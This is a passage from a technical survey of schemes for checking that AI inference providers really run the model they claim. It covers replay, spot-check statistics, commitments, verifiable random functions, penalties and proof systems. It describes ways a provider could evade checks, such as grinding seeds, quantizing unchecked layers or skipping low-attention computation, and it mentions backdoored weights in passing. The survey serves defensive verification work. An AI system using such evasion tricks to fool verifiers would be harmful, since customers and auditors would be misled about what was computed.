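Zhou and colleagues list six security goals for model services, and replay addresses only part of one, service integrity. Replay checks the provider's computation against the named weights, but it doesn't test whether those weights are any good. If the model gives false medical advice, an honest run and its replay will both produce the false advice. The check also passes if the weights contain a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that someone trained into them and that a particular input triggers), because the trusted copy contains it too.

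A passed check also doesn't protect the customer's data. A provider can store, read or sell every conversation without changing the model's hidden states. Replay may expose the data to more people, because the verifier needs the full text. If the verifier is an outside auditor, the customer has to trust the auditor as well.

Billing is a separate problem when a service hides part of its output. Reasoning models often write many more hidden tokens than visible ones, by a factor of over ten according to work cited by Zhou and colleagues, and the customer pays for both. A customer who can't see the hidden tokens can't count them, and can't replay the visible answer either, because the model's activations for that answer depend on them. An auditor with the full text could do both, and with a fixed seed could also detect padding. Zhou and colleagues describe a scheme for this problem called CoIn,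 in which the provider commits to fingerprints of the hidden tokens. CoIn detected inflated bills with a success rate of up to 94.7%, but it needs the provider's cooperation.

Replay also does not verify material from outside the model. If the provider inserts a web page or a calculator's result into the conversation, the verifier can check how the model continued from it, but not whether the page or result was genuine.

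## How many answers must be rechecked, and what must be fixed in advance?

A verifier can expose a provider that cheats regularly by replaying a limited random sample of its answers. The number of checks needed depends on how often the provider cheats and how often one check detects it. The verifier also has to allow for honest answers that fail by accident.

### The spot-check formula

Suppose a provider cheats on a share a of its requests, and a check (the replay of one randomly chosen answer) detects a cheated answer with probability d. To expose the provider, a check must land on a cheated answer and also detect the cheat, which happens with probability a·d. If the checks are independent, N of them all miss with probability

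(1 − a·d)^N.

For a 95% chance of at least one detection, this has to equal 5%, so

N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − a·d) ≈ 3/(a·d).

For example, a provider might slightly change the model on 10% of requests, and a strict test might detect the change in only 1% of the affected answers. Then a·d = 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and the verifier needs about 3,000 checks. The table shows how the number of checks changes with a and d.

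| Share of requests cheated | Checks needed if d = 0.95 | Checks needed if d = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 299 |
| 10% | 31 | 2,995 |
| 1% | 314 | 29,956 |

The formula does not include the provider's total traffic, so a large provider needs no more checks than a small one. But a verifier that replays 1% of the answers reaches 3,000 checks only after 300,000 answers, and by then the provider in the example has cheated 30,000 times.

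If all 3,000 checks pass, the verifier can conclude only that a·d is probably below 0.001. The provider may be honest, or it may be cheating on every request in a way that the test detects once in 2,000 answers.

### False alarms add up

Suppose an honest answer fails a check once in 100,000 times. Over 3,000 checks, the probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^3,000 ≈ 3%.

Among 1,000 honest providers, about 30 would fail at least once, so a verifier that punishes the first failure would wrongly punish those 30. It can avoid most of these mistakes by requiring two or three failures before it punishes a provider, but it then needs more checks. In the table, the chance of catching the provider from the example (a = 0.1, d = 0.01) stays at 95%.

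| Failures needed for a verdict | Checks needed | Honest providers condemned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,995 | 3% |
| 2 | about 4,740 | 0.11% |
| 3 | about 6,300 | 0.004% |

A binomial test turns this into a general rule. If honest answers fail at rate f, the probability of seeing m or more failures in n checks is

Σ C(n, k) × f^k × (1 − f)^(n−k), summing over k from m to n.

The verifier rejects the provider only if this probability is below a set limit, such as 0.1%. With 3,000 checks and f = 0.00001, the probability is 3% for one failure and 0.04% for two, so the verifier rejects the provider after two failures but not after one.

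Gonka, a network of independently owned GPUs, uses such a rule to test machines. According to Gonka's *Validate ML Node Deployment*, the machine under test recomputes vectors that a trusted server produced earlier (1,000 for one DeepSeek model). The software counts a vector as a mismatch if it is too far from the original, then applies a binomial test to the count, so a machine with a few mismatches can still pass. The test checks that a machine runs the model properly but doesn't show whether a particular customer was served honestly.

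No such rule helps much if honest answers fail checks about as often as cheating is detected. With f = 0.001, an honest provider would fail 3 of 3,000 checks on average, and the cheating one would fail 5.7. Telling them apart reliably would take close to 40,000 checks. The false positive rate per check therefore has to be well below a·d.

Published false-rejection rates are often higher than that. *VeriLLM*, which describes a verification protocol for networks of GPU owners, reports that its chosen limits detect 99.85% of attacks and wrongly reject 1.9% of honest runs. At that rate, an honest provider would fail about 57 of 3,000 checks. That many false failures would be tolerable when nearly every answer is bad, but they would hide a provider that cheats on 1% of requests.

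The binomial rule also assumes that f is the same for every honest provider, but it differs for providers with unusually noisy GPUs. Before punishing a provider for repeated failures, the verifier should replay the failed answers on the same kind of hardware.

### Commit first, then draw

Random checks are sound only if the provider cannot prepare for them. The two sides therefore need to act in this order:

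1. They agree on the model, the settings, the test's threshold, the number of checks and the number of failures that leads to a penalty.
2. For every request, the provider stores the prompt, the answer, the sampling seed (which the client should choose or help to choose) and the fingerprint.
3. At fixed times, for example every hour, the provider publishes a commitment to all the stored records.
4. A random draw then selects the records to check.
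5. The provider reveals those records, and the verifier compares them with the commitment and replays them.

If the draw came before the provider generated the answers, the provider could run the claimed model only on the selected requests. If it came between steps 2 and 3, a provider using a cheap model would need to run the cover-up prefill pass only on the selected answers.

Step 1 protects the provider, because a verifier that can keep checking indefinitely will eventually see an honest provider fail. At a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one false failure reaches 50% after about 69,000 checks.

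A provider might also refuse to reveal an incriminating record, so a missing record has to count as a failure. Or it might leave a bad answer out of the commitment. Customers can detect this if they get a signed receipt with each answer and check that the commitment includes that answer.

### Merkle trees and verifiable random functions

A provider could commit to a million records by publishing a million hashes, but a Merkle tree reduces this to one. With four records A, B, C and D, the provider hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs:

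- h(AB) = Hash(h(A) ‖ h(B)) and h(CD) = Hash(h(C) ‖ h(D));
- root = Hash(h(AB) ‖ h(CD)).

The provider publishes only the root. To prove later that C was in the tree, it reveals C, h(D) and h(AB). The verifier hashes C, combines the result with h(D) to compute h(CD), then combines that with h(AB) to compute the root. If the provider had changed C after publishing, the computed root would not match the published one. For a million records, such a proof contains 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

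The draw needs publicly checkable randomness that nobody can manipulate. A verifiable random function (VRF) provides this. The holder of a secret key uses it to compute a random-looking output from an input, along with a proof. Anyone with the matching public key can use the proof to confirm that the output is the only correct one for that input, so the holder can't keep redrawing until it gets a result it likes.

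*VeriLLM* gives the secret key to a scheduler, the server that distributes work. For each request, the scheduler uses the VRF to pick one machine to generate the answer and several others to verify it. It uses the VRF again to check the verifiers themselves. Since most providers are honest, a lazy verifier could report "pass" every time without running the model and would usually be right. The protocol prevents this as follows:

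1. Each verifier replays the answer and publishes the Merkle root of its hidden state for the last token, with every number as a separate leaf.
2. The scheduler then sends the verifiers the provider's hidden states. Each verifier compares them with its own and commits to a verdict.
3. The VRF, whose input includes all the published roots, selects some of the numbers. Each verifier reveals its values for them with Merkle proofs, and a program on a blockchain compares these with the provider's values.

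A verifier that skipped the replay has already published a root computed from wrong numbers. If a share α of its numbers is wrong, a sample of n misses all of them with probability (1 − α)^n, the same formula as for spot checks. With α = 5%, a sample of about 140 numbers reduces this probability to one in a thousand. In the experiments, cutting the sampled share from 1% to 0.2% raised the miss rate from below 0.01% to 1.6%.

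The security analysis in *VeriLLM* describes a simpler draw, in which the seed is a hash of all the published roots. The last verifier to publish can see everyone else's roots, so it can try many versions of its own and compute the seed for each. If 5% of its numbers are wrong and the sample contains 100, it needs about 170 tries to find a seed whose sample misses all the wrong ones. With the VRF, it could do this only with the scheduler's help. A public random value that appears after the deadline for publishing roots would prevent this entirely.

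### When cheating pays

A large enough penalty can make up for rare checks. In *Proof of Sampling*, Zhang and Wang (2024) calculate how large it must be. In their protocol, a provider computes an answer, and with probability p the network has a second, randomly chosen machine repeat the work. If the results differ, other participants decide who was wrong.

Let R be the payment for an answer, C the cost of computing it and S the penalty. An honest provider earns R − C. A provider that returns something without doing the work earns R if nobody checks and loses S if somebody does, which averages (1 − p)R − pS. Honesty pays better if p(R + S) > C. If the provider secretly controls a share r of the machines, the second machine may be an accomplice, and the condition becomes

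p > C / ((1 − r)(R + S)).

With C = 1, R = 1.2 and r = 10%, the network would have to check 93% of answers if there were no penalty, but only 1.1% with a penalty of 100.

The checks have to be automatic. If volunteers do the checking and earn money only by catching cheats, they will stop once everyone is honest, and cheating becomes profitable again. Zhang and Wang avoid this by fixing p in the protocol and paying the second machine whether or not it finds anything.

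They also assume that two honest machines always produce identical results, which they propose to achieve with fixed-point arithmetic or floating-point calculations in software. Their test therefore has no false positives and detects every cheat. A replay with a threshold offers neither, so its detection probability d and false positive rate f have to enter the calculation. If cheating saves an amount G per request, the two strategies earn on average:

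- honest: R − C − p·f·S;
- cheating: R − C + G − p·d·S.

Honesty pays better if

S > G / (p(d − f)).

*TAO*, a protocol for settling disputes over neural-network results, derives a condition of the same form. False positives raise the penalty needed to deter cheating and sometimes make honest providers pay it. At the smallest penalty that deters cheating, an honest provider loses an average of G·f/(d − f) per request. The table gives examples for p = 1% and a cheat that saves half the cost of serving a request. All amounts are multiples of that cost.

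| Detection probability d | False positive rate f | Smallest effective penalty | Honest provider's average loss per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.00001 | 53 | 0.000005 |
| 0.95 | 0.019 | 54 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.00001 | 5,005 | 0.0005 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 10,000 | 0.5 |

In the last row, deterring cheating costs an honest provider as much as cheating would save, so few honest providers would stay. Only a better test would reduce this average loss, because the loss does not depend on p and checking more often would not change it.

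A penalty also can't exceed what the provider has at stake. Gonka ties the penalty to the provider's recent income. According to Gonka's *Architecture*, a host that cheats loses its rewards for the whole epoch (about 24 hours), and the customer gets a refund. Suppose a host serves 10,000 requests in an epoch, earns 1.2 for each and saves 0.5 on the 10% where it cheats. Cheating gains the host 500 but risks 12,000, so it loses money on average if the chance of detection is above about 4%. Even with d = 0.01, 100 checks have a 9.5% chance of detecting the cheating.

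Gonka can also confiscate part of the host's deposit for invalid answers, but only once per epoch, according to its *FAQ*. A host that knows it has already failed therefore has little more to lose until the next epoch starts.

### What a replay costs

If prefill is r times cheaper per token than decode, replaying an answer of O tokens to a prompt of P tokens costs this share of the original inference:

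(P + O) / (P + r·O).

Karvonen and colleagues put r at three to five, and LMSYS's measurements for DeepSeek give 2.3. The third row of the next table uses the much higher ratio implied by timings in *VeriLLM*.

| Prefill advantage r | Prompt 512, answer 128 | Prompt 100, answer 1,000 | Prompt 8,000, answer 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 79% | 46% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 22% | 91% |
| 190 | 2.6% | 0.6% | 18% |

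Replay saves little work when the prompt is long, because the provider and the verifier both have to process the prompt in prefill. It saves the most on long answers, which probably helps explain why Prime Intellect needed only 1/25 as much work to check its reasoning models as to run them.

*VeriLLM* claims that verification takes about 1% as much computation as inference. It calculates this as P/(P + O) = 0.01, where P and O are the numbers of tokens in the prompt and the answer. The formula leaves out the computation needed to replay the answer, and it gives 1% only if the prompt makes up 1% of the text. For the paper's own experiment, with a prompt of 512 tokens and an answer of 128, it gives 80%. The measured times are more informative. Inference with a 7-billion-parameter model took 1,278 milliseconds, and the verifier's prefill took 33, or 2.6% as long.

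These are waiting times for one request, so they understate the relative GPU time of a replay on a busy server, where large batches reduce the GPU time needed to decode each token. The protocol also has several verifiers replay each request, and three verifiers would raise the 2.6% to nearly 8%.

*VeriLLM* measured an added blockchain fee of $0.0032 per request on a low-cost Ethereum network. At 10 cents per million tokens, the 640 tokens in the experiment would cost $0.000064, a fiftieth of the fee. A provider could spread part of the fee across thousands of answers by publishing one Merkle root for all of them.

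Checking fewer answers is the most effective way to reduce the cost of verification. Replaying 1% of them at 56% of the original cost adds 0.56% to the total cost. 3,000 checks of 640 tokens each come to only 1.9 million tokens, which a node of eight H100s could process in about 37 seconds at the prefill speed LMSYS measured.

### When two honest machines disagree

When a check fails, someone has to decide whether the provider cheated or the machines rounded differently. Some protocols settle this by having more machines check the answer. In *VeriLLM*, a provider that loses the first vote can pay for a second one with a larger group of verifiers. At the suggested payments, this is worthwhile only if the provider thinks it has a better than even chance of winning.

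The larger group can be expensive to run. If 70% of verifiers report correctly, the proof requires 58 verifiers for a 99% chance of the right result. If only 60% do, it requires about 230. The proof also assumes that honest results are nearly always close together. If an honest provider has an unusual GPU and the verifiers all have common ones, a larger group will probably make the same mistake as the smaller one.

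*TAO* instead looks for the exact step where the two computations part. It treats the model as a graph of operators, such as matrix multiplications and additions, and the four models in its tests have between 1,000 and 5,000 of them. The model's owner commits in advance to the weights, the graph and the normal error of each operator. A dispute then goes like this:

1. The provider divides the computation into N consecutive parts and publishes hashes of the inputs and outputs of each.
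2. The challenger recomputes the parts and names the first whose output differs by more than the permitted error.
3. The two sides repeat this within that part until a single operator remains.
4. They now agree on the operator's inputs, so only its output has to be judged.

With N = 2, each round halves the search. *TAO* needed 13 rounds for Qwen3-8B, and the challenger did 46% to 100% of the work of one pass through the model. For the smaller BERT model, dividing the search into 12 or more parts each round cut the number of rounds from about 11 to 3.

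The search deals with accumulated rounding errors because both sides start each part from the same inputs. At the last operator, only the rounding within that operator matters, and mathematics limits how large it can be. If a machine adds n numbers x₁ to xₙ in sequence and each addition has a relative rounding error of at most u, then

|computed sum − true sum| ≤ γ × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|), where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u).

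In 32-bit arithmetic, u is 2⁻²⁴, so γ is about 0.00024 for 4,096 numbers. But rounding errors rarely all have the same sign. If they are independent and average zero, the limit grows with the square root of n, and a limit of about 0.000015 holds with 99.93% probability.

Even this limit allows some cheating. In one experiment, an attacker altered many operators of Qwen3-8B within their limits to make the model choose a different next token. This succeeded in up to 2.4% of attempts with the square-root limits and up to 12.6% with the worst-case ones. The errors that *TAO* measured between four types of GPU are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits. When *TAO* set the limits at three times the measured errors, every attack failed.

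The protocol therefore uses both the theoretical and the measured limits. An output outside the theoretical limit proves that the provider did not perform the operation correctly. If the output is inside that limit, a small committee recomputes the operation and votes using the measured limits. This vote again requires most committee members to be honest.

With the measured limits, 1,000 honest inputs produced no disputes, but by the rule of three the false positive rate could still be as high as 0.3%. The tests used 32-bit arithmetic, while most providers use bf16. If every addition were rounded to bf16, the unit roundoff u would be 65,536 times larger and the theoretical limits would be nearly useless.

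*TAO* covers a single pass through the model. For a long answer, it suggests finding the first disputed token before searching for the operator, and using a fixed rule to choose between nearly tied tokens. But if the rule defines "nearly tied" as a gap below 0.01, two machines that both run the model correctly can compute gaps of 0.0099 and 0.0101 for the same tokens, and the rule would then apply on only one of them.

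### What decentralized networks do

Gonka combines random checks with reputation. In *Decentralized AI*, Liberman describes a scheme in which a host's share of the checking depends on its voting weight, which reflects its computing power. Together, the hosts check about one task in ten. A newcomer may have all its work checked. As its reputation grows, the share of its work that is checked falls to 1–10%, according to Gonka.

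This saves work, but a host can behave honestly until checks become rare and then start cheating. At a 1% check rate, the 3,000 checks from the earlier example require 300,000 tasks.

To decide whether to check a task, a host signs the task's ID with its private key and uses the signature as a random seed. Others can verify the signature, so a host can't skip an assigned check unnoticed. This works like a VRF if only one signature is valid for each ID. Some common schemes, such as ECDSA, allow many valid signatures per ID, so a host could keep signing until one gave the result it wanted. The provider records its evidence on the blockchain before the checks, as commit-then-draw requires.

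Liberman acknowledges that honest hosts' hardware gives varying results. If a check fails, hosts with a majority of the voting weight repeat it, and a host may make a limited number of errors before it faces a penalty.

Documents from other networks describe looser checks. According to Nesa's *Validation, Reputation, and Miner Lifecycle*, the network accepts results unless someone proves them wrong. It checks the output's shape, the response time and the provider's reputation, and has other machines repeat some of the work. A quantized model would easily pass the shape and timing checks, since its outputs have the same shape and arrive sooner. *Trust, but verify* (2025) proposes that validators keep sampling providers and vote on their answers. This works only while most of the compared providers run the right model.

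Ambient's *Proof of Logits* makes the boldest claim, that verification adds less than 0.1% overhead. The provider hashes the full list of logits for every token. A validator picks one token at random, computes its logits and compares the hashes. The claimed overhead is so low because an answer may have 4,000 tokens and the validator generates only one.

That count omits the prefill of the text before the chosen token. For a 4,000-token answer, this averages 2,000 tokens plus the prompt. If prefill takes one-fifth as much compute per token as decode, the check takes at least 10% of the compute needed to generate the answer.

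The larger problem is that the hashes must match exactly. Ambient says it converts logits into a form that is the same on all hardware, but does not explain how. Rounding logits to a grid before hashing fails by a wider margin than it does for hidden states, because Llama 3.1 computes about 128,000 logits for each token. If each logit differs by 0.01 between honest runs and logits cross cell boundaries independently, the grid cells must be about 127,000 wide for a 99% chance of a match. Logits usually span a few dozen at most, so every model would produce the same hash.

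Hashing only the order of the top few tokens would be more stable, but near ties would still change the hash, and a quantized copy would often give the same order. Arithmetic that is identical on every chip would solve the problem, but such methods are usually slower and less flexible. Ambient could settle the question by publishing how often hashes from honest runs match across several types of GPU. Its customers cannot measure this themselves because the API does not yet return the verification data.

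## Can a provider be checked without a full copy of the model?

To replay an answer, a verifier needs the model's weights, a GPU that can run them and the full text the model received. Developers of closed models keep the weights secret and often hide the system prompt and the model's reasoning, so an outsider cannot replay their answers. Even with open weights, a verifier may not have enough GPU memory. Baser and colleagues found that a TOPLOC verifier for Llama 2 13B used 71 gigabytes, more than any consumer graphics card has.

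The provider can instead do most of the computation for the check by proving that it computed the answer correctly. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the secret data in the computation. But proving every step of a language model's computation is slow. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, timed one such system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds to prove one pass through Llama 2 7B.

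Four schemes from 2026 check only a sample of the provider's computation. The provider records the computation, commits to the record, and must then prove or reveal whatever is selected at random. All four require the provider to change its serving software, and most also rely on another party.

| Scheme | What the verifier needs | Who else must be honest | What stays secret | How it tolerates rounding |
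|---|---|---|---|---|
| *IMMACULATE* | No weights or GPU | The maker of the secure processor that produces the proof | Weights, architecture and logits | Calibrated limits on the distance between logits |
| Baser and colleagues | The weights, but no GPU | Whoever ran the one-time setup | Hidden states that the provider does not open | A fixed tolerance for each recomputed number |
| Anchuri and colleagues | A commitment to the weights | Whoever computed that commitment | Weights and activations outside the sample | Not specified, since the check requires equality |
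| Song | A commitment to the weights and an ordinary CPU | In the faster mode, the source of a random seed | Weights, hidden prompts, hidden reasoning and activations | An error limit for each operation |

### What a commitment to secret weights establishes

Anyone with an open model's published weights can recompute the commitment and confirm that it belongs to the named model. Nobody outside the company can do this for a closed model, so the provider could commit to a quantized copy from the start and consistently serve that copy. Anchuri and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that someone computes the commitment correctly when training ends.

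Without that assumption, a customer learns only that the provider keeps using the same model. That still rules out switching to a cheaper model at busy times. The provider could also answer public benchmark questions and prove that the answers came from the committed weights, which would show how well the committed model performs.

### Proving a distance between logits

*IMMACULATE* lets a provider prove how far its logits were from those of a full-precision run without revealing either set. The provider first publishes a hash of the full-precision model. During each request, its server records the logits behind every sampled token and, in a mixture-of-experts model, every selection of experts. The server then sends a commitment to these logits with the answer.

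An auditor sends requests that look like ordinary traffic and reveals its identity only after receiving the answer and the commitment. The provider must then prove four things:

- the recorded logits lead to the choices the server made;
- the full-precision model, made to follow the same choices, gives the reference logits ℓ\*(i);
- the choices lead to the answer and the token count that the provider reported;
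- the distances between ℓ(i) and ℓ\*(i) have the distribution that the provider reports.

The last item is the logit distance distribution, the distribution of D(ℓ(i), ℓ\*(i)) over all the choices in an answer. The main experiments measure D as the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities:

D = ½ × (|p(1) − q(1)| + |p(2) − q(2)| + …).

If the server gives "river", "lake" and "sea" probabilities of 0.55, 0.38 and 0.07 and the reference gives 0.653, 0.293 and 0.054, the distance is about 0.10.

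In replay of a mixture-of-experts model, rounding can lead the reference to choose a different expert from the one the server used. Having the reference follow the server's choice avoids this problem, and the proof separately measures how close the reference came to choosing that expert itself.

The server can store only which K tokens scored highest instead of all the logits, which reduces the record to about a kilobyte per token for the largest open models. The proof then computes the smallest total change to the reference logits that would give them the same top K. For example, if K is 1, the server's top token was "lake", and the reference has "river" at 4.00 and "lake" at 3.98, a change of 0.02 is enough. Because the record omits the scores of the stored tokens, it gives less evidence of how the server sampled one of them.

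The full record gives some protection against a provider that writes the text with a cheaper model and then computes the promised model's logits, because the logits and the sampling seed together must reproduce each token. But the provider chooses the seed after seeing the prompt, so it can still try different seeds to influence a short answer.

### How many altered answers an audit catches

*IMMACULATE* tested the method on two dense models and two mixture-of-experts models. The substitutes were FP8 copies and, for the dense models, a smaller model of the same family (Llama 3 8B in place of 70B, and Qwen3-14B in place of 32B). The table below gives the share of choices with a distance above 0.1, then the share of altered answers that the audit flagged. The ranges cover three question sets.

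| Model | Honest bf16: distance above 0.1 | FP8: distance above 0.1 | Smaller model: distance above 0.1 | FP8 answers flagged | Smaller model's answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.017% | 1.7% | 11% | 5.3–9.7% | 42–99% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.17% | 4.8% | 28% | 1.3–3.6% | 96–97% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.074% | 5.5% | not tested | 2.0–5.0% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.0066% | 1.6% | not tested | 3.0–10.3% | not tested |

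Honest runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which caused serious problems for the DiFR scores, have fewer large distances here than those of the dense Qwen3-32B. Forcing the choice of experts probably helps, but using only one type of GPU may help too.

The audit flags an answer if more than a fraction t₂ of its choices have a distance above t₁. To set these limits, the provider runs a calibration set through both its real service and the quantized version it promises not to use. The auditor then picks the pair of limits with the lowest estimated false positive rate among those that flag at least 5% of the quantized answers.

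This procedure largely explains why the audit flags so few FP8 answers. In 300 tokens from Llama 3 70B, an FP8 copy makes about five choices with a distance above 0.1, while an honest run averages about 0.05 such choices, so a more sensitive test should be possible. When *IMMACULATE* raised the 5% requirement to 7%, detection for this model rose from 6.2% to 9.4% across the three question sets, and the estimated false positive rate rose from 1 in 100 million to 4 in 10 million.

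The false positive rates are the weak point. The published detection rates assume at most one false positive in 100,000 honest answers, but the evaluation had only 900 answers per model after calibration. None of the honest answers failed, which by the rule of three puts the rate below about 0.33%. *IMMACULATE* extrapolates to 1 in 100,000 using extreme value theory, which fits a curve to the largest honest scores and extends it beyond the data.

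The proposed audit checks 3,000 answers a day and rejects a provider after four flagged answers. If a provider alters 10% of its answers and the audit flags 1% of those, the provider averages three flags a day and reaches four on about 35% of days, so it would almost certainly fail within a month. But if the audit wrongly flags 0.1% of an honest provider's answers, that provider also averages three flags a day and fails just as often. The 900 answers do not rule out that false positive rate.

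Recording and committing to the logits reduced throughput by 0.3% to 1.0%. Proving one audited answer takes 400 to 900 times as long as generating it. At 400 times, 3,000 proofs take as much machine time as 1.2 million ordinary answers, although on CPUs instead of GPUs. That would add little to the workload of a company that serves billions of requests a day, but a host with a million requests a day would use more machine time on the proofs than on answering requests.

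The prototype produces its proofs in an Intel TDX enclave, an isolated part of a processor that attests to the code it ran. The verifier therefore has to trust Intel, despite the abstract's claim of auditing "without trusted hardware". The design doesn't need secure GPUs, so the provider can keep its existing inference hardware. A zero-knowledge proof could replace the enclave but would take much more computation.

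The proof of the token count is meant to prevent providers from overbilling for hidden reasoning. *IMMACULATE* shows mathematically that inflating the count is a form of model substitution, but includes no experiment on inflated counts.

### Recomputing a few steps

A verifier can also check individual steps of the computation. The provider commits to its intermediate values, and the verifier tests whether some of them follow from the values just before them. Both sides start each step from the same inputs, as in *TAO*, so earlier rounding errors do not accumulate.

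In the scheme of Baser and colleagues, the provider commits to the hidden states from every block of layers and publishes one 48-byte value for the whole answer. The verifier then picks some layers and, within them, some entries. For each entry, the provider reveals the committed inputs. The verifier, which has the weights, recomputes the entry and accepts it if

|recomputed value − committed value| ≤ ε.

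This takes a small fraction of the model's arithmetic, so a CPU is enough. Suppose the provider altered a layer, the verifier picks that layer with probability p, and a share ρ of its entries is wrong by more than ε. If the verifier checks k entries in each layer it picks, it detects the change with probability at least about

p × (1 − (1 − ρ)^k).

With p = 0.5, ρ = 10% and k = 20, this is 44%. Checking more entries cannot raise it above 50%, because the verifier skips the layer half the time.

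Baser and colleagues rank layers by a statistic of their weights that predicts how strongly a change would affect the output. If the verifier always checked the same high-ranking layers, a provider that knew the ranking could alter the others undetected. In their test of this attack, all the alterations escaped detection, although only 4% changed the output. With random selection, 20% of alterations escaped and 11% both escaped and changed the output. Combining ranked and random selection gives every layer some chance of being checked, as long as the verifier has the resources to check any one of them. That matters for quantization, because a provider can save money by quantizing unchecked layers even when the output stays the same.

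In the cost-cutting tests, the scheme of Baser and colleagues detected 90% of 4-bit runs, compared with 62% for TOPLOC. It also detected 92% of low-rank approximations, compared with TOPLOC's 73%, and 99% of skipped layers, compared with 97%.

Local checks should have an advantage here, because a rough approximation is visible in the layer where it occurs. But Baser and colleagues chose the attacks in their test, including how many layers to alter and how coarse to make the approximations. They report neither a false positive rate nor the value of ε, and a small enough ε would flag every run, altered or honest. They also used TOPLOC's original limits, so a comparison with a calibrated test such as Activation-DiFR would be more informative.

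The verifier must also trust the one-time setup. The commitments use public parameters computed from secret random numbers, which someone has to generate and then destroy. Anyone who kept the secret numbers could make a commitment appear to contain false values. Having several organisations run the setup together reduces this risk. If many verifiers divide the layers among themselves, enough of them must do their share of the work honestly.

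Baser and colleagues acknowledge that their commitments do not establish where a computation came from. Unless the verifier also checks the sampling, a provider could probably still generate the text with a different model, run the claimed model over that text in a prefill pass, and commit to that pass.

### Following a path through the network

Anchuri and colleagues remove the need to hold the weights by having the provider reveal the few that each check uses. The provider publishes a Merkle root of the weights once and sends another, covering all its activations, with each answer. The check then works backwards:

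1. The verifier picks a random number a(j) from the model's output layer.
2. The provider reveals a(j), all the activations a(i) that feed into it and the weights w(i, j) that connect them.
3. The verifier checks that a(j) = φ(Σ w(i, j) × a(i)), where φ is the layer's activation function.
4. The verifier picks one of the a(i) at random and repeats the check for it, layer by layer, until it reaches the input.

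Checking isolated numbers works less well than checking a path, because related models differ little in their early layers, where many random checks would land. A path always includes the late layers, and it ends at the prompt, which the provider cannot change.

Each check reveals part of the model to the verifier. For Llama 2 7B, a single path contains about 3 megabytes of weights before compression, so after roughly 4,000 checks the verifiers would together have received as much data as the whole model contains, though with some repeats. Anchuri and colleagues suggest using a zero-knowledge proof in each check to hide the weights, but have not built this. Without such proofs, the scheme suits customers who use open models and have little hardware, but not customers of closed models.

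The evidence for the scheme comes from measurements of how far apart different models' activations are. Anchuri and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B Chat with the base model Meta fine-tuned it from, using 25 token sequences. The average separation grew from 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last. This is encouraging because the two models' weights differ by only about 5%.

However, the separation is not quite the quantity that the verifier checks. With f as one layer of the claimed model, a as the claimed model's activations and b as the substitute's,

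separation = |f(a) − f(b)|.

The verifier compares the substitute's next activation, b′, with f(b), and never sees a. The paper's measurements show that the two models have different internal values, but the paper does not report how large the error |b′ − f(b)| would be at each step of the check. A fine-tuned model will probably produce some error, since its weights differ.

Anchuri and colleagues also do not say how much error an honest provider should be allowed. Their protocol requires exact equality, which an honest provider's GPU would often fail to achieve. A workable tolerance must be larger than an honest provider's rounding errors and smaller than the error from a substitute model. Their experiments do not measure either error or test a quantized copy. The formal guarantee covers only substitutes whose outputs differ substantially from the claimed model's, so it may not cover a good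 8-bit copy.

Anchuri and colleagues also tried to forge activations. In 3.5 million sampled paths through forged runs of Llama 2 7B Chat, the separation never fell below 0.37. This shows only that one optimization method failed, so forging may still be possible. A single path is also likely to miss a small change. If the provider falsifies one number in a layer of 4,096, a random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of including it. Checking more paths raises the chance of detection, but each one adds megabytes to the proof and reveals more weights.

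### Proving what a production server computed

Song's FlashProve-Next combines local checks with zero-knowledge proofs, so the verifier can test steps of the computation without seeing them. Its public commitment covers the weights, the number formats, the hidden prompts and the sampling rule. With this commitment, the request, the visible answer and a proof, anyone can check that:

- the provider has a record of a computation that used the committed model and settings;
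- this computation produced the visible answer, including any hidden reasoning along the way;
- the share of the computation outside the rounding limits and the share of tokens that break the sampling rule are both below public thresholds.

The server runs as usual in bf16 or FP8 while added software records the inputs and outputs of its operations. A separate program later selects random blocks of the computation, favoring those that require more compute. Inside the proof, it recomputes each selected block from the recorded inputs and checks that the recorded output is within an error limit for that operation. zkLLM and similar systems instead prove the computation of a fixed integer version of the model, which can diverge from the floating-point computation that produced the customer's answer.

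That divergence could leave an honest provider unable to produce a proof when two tokens are nearly tied. Song adds that these failures leak information because they depend on the secret activations. FlashProve-Next accepts ordinary rounding if the GPU software stays within the error limits. Song checked much of the protocol's mathematics in Lean, but only measurements can show whether a particular GPU meets those limits.

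The default threshold for bad computation is one half, measured by the compute it takes. At or above that threshold, each random sample misses the bad computation with a probability of at most ½, and 105 samples all miss it with a probability of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a provider that retries 2⁶⁴ times would succeed with a probability of only about 2⁻⁴¹. The stricter mode takes 105 samples from each of three pools, 315 in total. A faster mode takes 153 in total and draws them with a random seed from outside, so the provider cannot retry as freely.

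The guarantee doesn't hold below the threshold, so a provider that skips 49% of the computation in every answer can still pass. Song argues that realistic cheats are much coarser. Sending a request to a model that needs less computation makes every block bad. Quantizing all the matrix multiplications makes blocks that account for 68% of the computation bad, or 100% under the accounting rule that Song adopts. A provider could mix two models to stay below half, but it would need memory for both and would save at most half the computation.

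A provider can still save some computation without being detected by ignoring earlier tokens that receive very little attention, because the effect on the output is smaller than permitted rounding. Song measured the most a provider could save this way on Qwen3-4B, assuming it knew in advance which tokens to ignore. The maximum saving was 12–15% of the computation with 4,000 tokens of context and 34–55% with 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. Recording one more value from each attention operation reduced these ranges to 6–8% and 19–37%.

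Song also describes a trick in which the provider sets the internal values of the earlier text to zero above a certain layer. Later steps are still consistent with the zeros, and the provider could save about 70% of the work of processing and storing that text. Nobody has measured how much this would harm the answers. Song leaves the trick outside the guarantee because it would make sense only as an attack on this proof system, but a provider that expects these proofs might have reason to try it.

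### What the proofs cost

The schemes differ by several orders of magnitude in the work they require. The first row, a full proof with zkLLM, is for comparison.

| Scheme | Model tested | Provider's extra work | Data sent | Verifier's time |
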